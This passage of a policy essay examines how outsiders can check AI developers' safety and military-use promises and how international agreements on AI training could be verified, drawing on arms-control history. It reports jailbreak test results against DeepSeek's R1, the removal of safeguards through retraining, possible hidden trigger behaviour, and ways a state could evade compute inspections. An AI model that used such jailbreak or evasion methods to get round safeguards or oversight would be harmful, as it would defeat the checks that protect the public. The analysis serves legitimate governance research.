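| Red lines, in any area | No model crossed one |

An update in February 2026 used harder tests for cyber-attacks and other risks, but its five areas did not include biological or chemical weapons. Readers of the two reports can see the methods, repeat many of the tests and dispute the thresholds. The institute is state-backed, but it published worrying results about Chinese models, which gave outsiders some reason to take it seriously.

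Individual companies have published less. DeepSeek reported safety tests of its R1 model in a September 2025 article in *Nature*. It rated the model's safety without its filtering system as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with the filtering on. It also warned that attackers could get past R1's refusals, and that anyone could weaken a public model's safeguards by training it further. The filters run on DeepSeek's service and do not come with the weights, so the better rating does not apply to a copy on a military server.

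### Open weights as a check

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, whatever Chinese law requires of its developer. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own machines. Under a common jailbreaking technique, one version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI may be biased, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win customers. However, a university in Brazil or Singapore can repeat the test on the same weights, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon and its contractors can test Anthropic's Claude Gov this way.

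Outsiders can also look for behaviour that a developer has not disclosed. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write software and counted how often the code had serious security flaws. The rate was 19 percent for ordinary requests and 27 percent when the prompt mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended this, and thought that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have caused it by accident. The test worked because somebody guessed which words to try, but a deliberate trigger might be an obscure phrase that no tester would think of.

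A usage restriction on an open model is much weaker. DeepSeek's licence for its earlier models forbade "military use in any way", and Zhipu's licence for a GLM model released in June 2024 also ruled out military purposes. Four months later, the PLA was asking for GLM on its office network. Zhipu may have sold the PLA a separate licence, or the PLA may have ignored the terms; outsiders cannot tell which. In 2025 both companies released new models under the MIT licence, which allows any use, including military use. They could hardly have enforced the earlier restrictions, particularly against their own army, but anyone who had taken those restrictions seriously lost an assurance about military use.

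Meta had the same problem with its Llama models, whose terms prohibited use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted an early Llama model with about 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Meta said that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also said that one outdated model mattered little when China was investing heavily in its own AI.

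Meta had a point, because the paper described a research project, the model was small and the researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. But Meta had no practical way to enforce its terms, since it had no access to the researchers' computers, could not withdraw the model file and was unlikely to win a case against the PLA in a Chinese court.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. This was an exception to the ban on military use that Meta had just accused the PLA of breaking. Meta argued that American open models should serve the security of the United States and its allies. That position is defensible, since a company may reasonably favour one country's military over another's. But the ban had restrained only those who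 respected Meta's terms, which included the Pentagon but not the Chinese researchers, who had used Llama without permission.

Developers have more control over closed models, but not complete control. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic can close an account if they discover such use, but they cannot take back the outputs or switch off a model trained on them.

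| Promise about an open model | Can outsiders check it? | Can the developer enforce it after release? |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses dangerous requests | Yes, for the released version | No, because anyone can retrain the model |
| It has no hidden behaviour | Partly, since tests can find faults but not rule them out | No, if somebody else changes a copy |
| Armed forces will not use it | Rarely, unless a tender, paper or leak reveals the use | No |
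| The developer will not release a model that is too dangerous | They can test any model it releases | No, because it cannot recall the weights |

### A dangerous model that nobody can recall

Zhipu's latest model is a difficult test of the company's Seoul promise. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this report and a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that the model was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. The committee adds that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

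Zhipu published the model's weights, which it can never withdraw, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos, a model of similar ability, too dangerous for general release. Zhipu could argue that defenders had used those months to repair many flaws, that other models were about to reach the same level, and that an open model helps companies that could never have had access to Mythos. These points have some merit, and Anthropic's safety policy now takes rivals' progress into account too. But an outsider would need to compare the model with a threshold Zhipu had published in advance to decide whether Zhipu broke its promise.

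Chinese developers may not keep their models open. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The government has supported open models to gain influence abroad, so it could also decide that the best ones are too valuable to share. Foreigners could then still test the models they had already downloaded, but for newer ones they would have to rely on what developers chose to disclose within the limits of Chinese secrecy law.

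## International verification when the same firms serve armies

A government that distrusts a foreign developer's promises could negotiate limits with the developer's own government and verify compliance without relying on that government's word. For frontier AI, verification would probably mean putting foreign inspectors or instruments in data centres whose owners also supply the host country's armed forces. No government is known to have accepted that, and the history of arms control helps explain why.

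### Why inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when doing so would save both sides money, because inspections can expose military weaknesses. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors.

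In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches for signs of it. If the watcher detects cheating, the deal ends. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has reason to keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance. W is the value of the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to get them. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 20, W = 100 and k = 2, the left-hand side is 2 + 18τ and the right-hand side is 8, so τ must be at least one-third.

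Suppose spies and satellites raise τ only to 0.2. Inspections could raise it to the required one-third, but they would also give the watching state information that helps it in a war. If that state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal once τ passed 0.3, no level of inspection would satisfy both states. If that point came at 0.6, any τ between one-third and 0.6 would work. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapons were.

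Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence and largely presumed that the programmes were continuing. A government that kept inspectors away from an AI data centre might likewise have nothing forbidden inside, but its rivals would find that hard to believe.

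Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies could count ships under construction. They failed to agree on limits for air and ground forces, which would have required inspections. Most Cold War arms agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection is least risky where civilian firms with no role in security run the sites, and most risky where the military runs them and keeps other secrets there. A developer that starts serving the armed forces therefore makes its sites riskier to inspect, even if it never breaks a safety promise.

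### Placing AI in the scheme

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the effect of a technology's civilian uses on arms control depends on how they change the information each side needs and can safely reveal. Almost every technology has civilian uses, and these don't by themselves prevent control. Control is hardest when military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. The similarity means inspectors need closer access to tell the versions apart, and the widespread use means this access exposes more unrelated secrets.

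AI looks like a bad case on both counts, but its parts differ.

| Part of AI | Can an inspector tell military from civilian use? | How much do the two sectors share? |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | Seldom from outside | Some companies serve both, often from separate machines |
| AI chip | No | Both can use the same chips |
| General-purpose model | Only by seeing how someone uses it | One training run can supply both |
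| Software built for one weapon | Usually, given access to the code | Little, but it sits among other military secrets |

General-purpose models pose the hardest problem for international verification. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell models to the public and supply related ones to the Pentagon, so a foreign inspector who studied a public model closely might find weaknesses that the military version shares. Putting classified work in a separate building would protect the military's data but would not remove this risk.

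Battleships were easy to limit because they were recognisable and impossible to hide. Weapon software is harder to limit. An inspector who read it could easily recognise it, but it fits on a small drive and anyone can copy it in minutes.

Large training runs are a more promising subject for verification than military fine-tuning. Coe and Vaynman contrast making fissile material, which takes large plants and a long time, with turning it into a weapon, which a state can do quickly at many military sites. Training a frontier model resembles making the material, and fine-tuning it for war resembles building the weapon. An agreement on training might therefore be possible where one on military fine-tuning isn't.

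Such an agreement would also be easier to check if it covered everyone. To enforce a limit on all large training runs, inspectors need only measure the computing, whatever its purpose. If the agreement excludes the armed forces, as the EU's AI Act does, inspectors must also establish which computing is military, which is the hardest thing to establish with this technology.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

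Nuclear safeguards already contain a military exclusion. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under agreements based on a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 of the model, drafted with submarine reactors in mind, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits.

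The state must declare that it won't use the material for explosives, and must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The arrangement may not involve "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so the agency knows how much material is exempt from safeguards but not what the navy does with it. No state had used the clause when Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, opened talks with the agency about it.

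A similar clause for AI would let a state declare a number of exempt chips without saying what they are used for. The count would be useful, but it would be less likely to reveal misuse than an accounting of reactor fuel. A navy that diverted fuel to a bomb would have to remove it from the submarine and process it, and the shortfall might be detected later. Chips could be used to train a forbidden model and then returned to sorting satellite images without changing the count.

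Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, including a military one. The host can protect its secrets through managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, restrict which samples inspectors analyse and let them enter only a random selection of buildings. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

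During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may log off computer systems. This makes sense in a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes, but in a data centre the inspectors need to examine the computers. The host may also take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the site. Traces of nerve agent can survive that long, whereas a technician could delete a model and its records in an afternoon. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, so the procedure is untested against a host determined to cheat.

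The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine agency that secretly developed biological weapons. Biopreparat also did real civilian work, so its buildings, equipment and staff had an innocent explanation. The deception lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, while Soviet officials still denied the weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it the following year.

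Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took about 16 years for an insider to give foreign governments a detailed account. Staff therefore cannot be relied on to expose a secret AI programme quickly, particularly one that needs only a few hundred of them. Biopreparat also hid forbidden work under a civilian label, the opposite of using a military exclusion. An AI agreement that inspected only civilian sites would catch work hidden this way but miss the same work at an exempt military site, and inspecting only military sites would have the reverse problem.

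### Checking large-scale training

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how inspectors might check AI developers. They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and divide the task into four parts:

- confirming that a developer trained and ran its declared models as it described
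- confirming that those models meet the rules, for example by passing safety tests
- accounting for all the computing at known data centres
- ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips

A state that wants to cheat will choose the weakest part of the verification system. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching it in each of three parts but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, it will build a hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught will be 20 percent.

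The simplest tool is a register of chips, which inspectors can compare with sales records and with what they count on site. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so it is practical to start counting at production. A count shows how much computing a site could do, but not what computing it has done.

Records of computation can fill some of that gap. A developer might save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors would pick stretches of the training at random, repeat them on a small set of computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one about 95 percent of the time. This test would not detect a second training run missing from the records, so inspectors would also have to show that the declared work used up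 all the available computing.

The six kinds of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe could each contribute to that, and military ties affect them differently.

| Evidence | How it works | Main weakness | Likely effect of military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | The maker or owner may have tampered with it | Armed forces may refuse chips that report to foreigners |
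| Network taps | A device records data passing between chips | Unsolved technical and security problems | The data may be classified |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured use must match declared work | Margins of error can hide small jobs | The readings reveal less, but may show the tempo of operations |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Conspirators may be few and loyal | Secrecy laws may forbid staff to report |
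| Interviews | Inspectors compare the accounts of several employees | Some people lie well | Cleared staff may be unable to answer |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages | Others can't easily confirm the findings | Military sites are better protected |

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six methods could eventually provide separate evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They caution that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need the least preparation, but secrecy laws damage them most directly.

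Newer research has narrowed some of the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, without a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how a developer used its computers, though the method doesn't address undeclared sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether inspectors could detect such sites on the sea floor by their heat or sound, or with cameras.

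*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States develop verification methods at a national laboratory, with a defence contract for the chipmaker NVIDIA. That might be the fastest way to get working hardware, but Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device designed by an American defence contractor unless their own engineers could take it apart or help build it.

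Harack and colleagues at Oxford, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), sensibly assess several possible agreements separately, because each would need a different amount of access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders already have substantial political will to cooperate. That is reasonable in a study of technical options, but it leaves aside whether the armed forces would allow those leaders to let inspectors into the buildings.

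### An illustration: 500,000 exempt chips

Suppose two countries agree to cap any single training run at 10^26 operations. Inspectors may visit every civilian data centre, but the agreement exempts military ones. One country declares 500,000 chips at exempt sites. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. These figures are invented, but the chip's speed is realistic.

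In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the exempt chips perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

That is about fifteen times the cap. If the chips were used together on one model, they would exceed the cap in less than six days. Inspectors could check every civilian site flawlessly and still not detect this.

Partially opening the exempt sites would be of limited help, because around 32,000 of the chips, or 6.4 percent, could reach the cap in 90 days while the rest did legitimate work. Over a full year, about 8,000 would be enough. Inspectors with power meters would therefore have to account for the exempt computing to within a few percent, and the armed forces would have to explain their workloads precisely enough to make that possible.

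Satellite images can't show which model the chips at a site are training. They could probably reveal where the sites are, because half a million chips need about 700 megawatts (at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment), which is hard to conceal. But the inspectors already know the locations, because the host has declared them.

The hypothetical cap may also be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore have obeyed the cap and still built several of the year's most capable models.

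Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had estimated that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given capability level to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days today would need about 5,400 next year and 900 the year after. The last figure is below the "thousands" of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, but that would bring more sites under inspection, including universities and ordinary businesses.

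Kaplan also said that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate it for models anyone can buy, they are unlikely to do better for a model only an army has seen. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for his own figure, though rerunning parts of the training could in principle confirm it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends monitoring the armed forces' computing directly, and hypothesizes that the amount of computing predicts some military risks better than it predicts the risks of AI in general. One reason to doubt this is that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes, as Baker and colleagues point out. A program that guides a drone to a tank needs far less computing than a chatbot. Limits on computing are better suited to dangers from the most capable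 general models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

### Where the talks stand

Governments are far from agreeing to inspections. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a short political statement with no means of verification, and inspectors could hardly verify it without access to each country's most secret systems. It may still hold, because no president wants to hand that decision to a machine. But, like the nuclear bans proposed in Congress, it allows AI to influence the decision.

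The United States and China had held their first official AI talks in Geneva that May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the United States as treating the talks mainly as risk management, while China saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. After Presidents Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026, trade negotiators did most of the coordination, according to Fudan University. These negotiators meet often, which helps, but they don't have the authority to open a military site for inspection.

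On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that he called it a move "from opaque to more transparency". The United States kept its chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Less than a week later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

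*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the two countries' talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". The difference may mean little, since President Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, but an agreement with inspections would need a shared definition of what it covered.

Bessent later said he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of consequential decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists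 that one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A military accident would be the hardest to report. If an army's AI agent broke into a foreign network by mistake, a prompt warning might prevent retaliation, but it would also reveal that the army had such an agent. Because the sender decides what to disclose, the reporting channel avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the receiver cannot be sure that silence means nothing has happened.

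Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on AI guardrails. A single report from a minor outlet is weak evidence, and the phrase could cover anything from a telephone line to limits on training. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

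Some supporters value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials argued the talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. This argument is persuasive in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to say less. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off can therefore arise in diplomatic talks as well as at missile bases.

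Multilateral efforts have mostly avoided military AI or produced non-binding texts. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding AI treaty, excludes national defence, and the United Nations limited its new scientific panel on AI to non-military matters. A separate series of summits covers military use. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed a set of non-binding principles. The United States and China did not, although both had endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023.

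### What integration leaves possible

State integration makes some agreements impractical for now, but others need little or no access to military secrets.

| Possible agreement | What the other side would need to see | How much military ties matter |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | Nothing beyond the warning | Little, but military incidents may go unreported |
| Test models before public release | The released model and the test results | Little for public models; military versions stay outside |
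| Limit the total power of AI data centres | Buildings and electricity supply | Moderately, if military sites count towards the limit |
| Cap training, with military sites exempt | Civilian records only | Severely, because the exempt chips can break the cap |
| Cap training everywhere | Records from military sites too | Severely, because those records expose secrets |
| Keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Nuclear command systems | Almost entirely |

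A limit on total electrical power deserves more attention than it gets because it would avoid the worst of the inspection problem. Each side could check it largely from outside, as the naval powers once checked battleships, without having to separate military from civilian work. The limit would be crude, since it would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and better algorithms would weaken it every year. Armed forces would also object to sharing a fixed amount of electricity with commercial software companies.

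A narrow agreement, such as a promise to test commercial chatbots, may miss the gravest risk if that risk comes from a secret military model. It could even do harm if governments cited it as proof that they had AI under control. Many Cold War agreements had the same defect because they covered only the weapons that satellites could count. They still gave each side better information about the other, and inspections followed where the security risk of allowing them became acceptable. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, reached after earlier talks had failed, allowed Soviet and American inspectors onto each other's sites.

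Governments could also make their AI sites safer to inspect by keeping classified work on separate machines in separate buildings. Foreign inspectors could then enter a civilian training centre without coming near a military network. They could also limit the number of exempt chips. In the earlier example, a 90-day run on about 30,000 exempt chips would stay just under the cap, although a longer run could exceed it. The Pentagon or the PLA might reject such a limit, but the other side would then learn something about the size of that military's plans.

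A severe accident could change what governments will accept. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to unusually quick international cooperation. But leaders seeking an agreement after a crisis could use only verification methods that engineers had already built and tested. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

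Developers could begin testing verification methods before there is a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot programmes, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which experts try to evade inspectors. A company could let a foreign team try to verify a small commercial training run that involved no government work. A company that also supplied the armed forces would probably need its own government's consent, and officials who worry about foreigners studying their supplier might refuse. A developer without military customers would find such a trial easier to arrange, but the result would provide less evidence about the companies that foreign governments most want to check.
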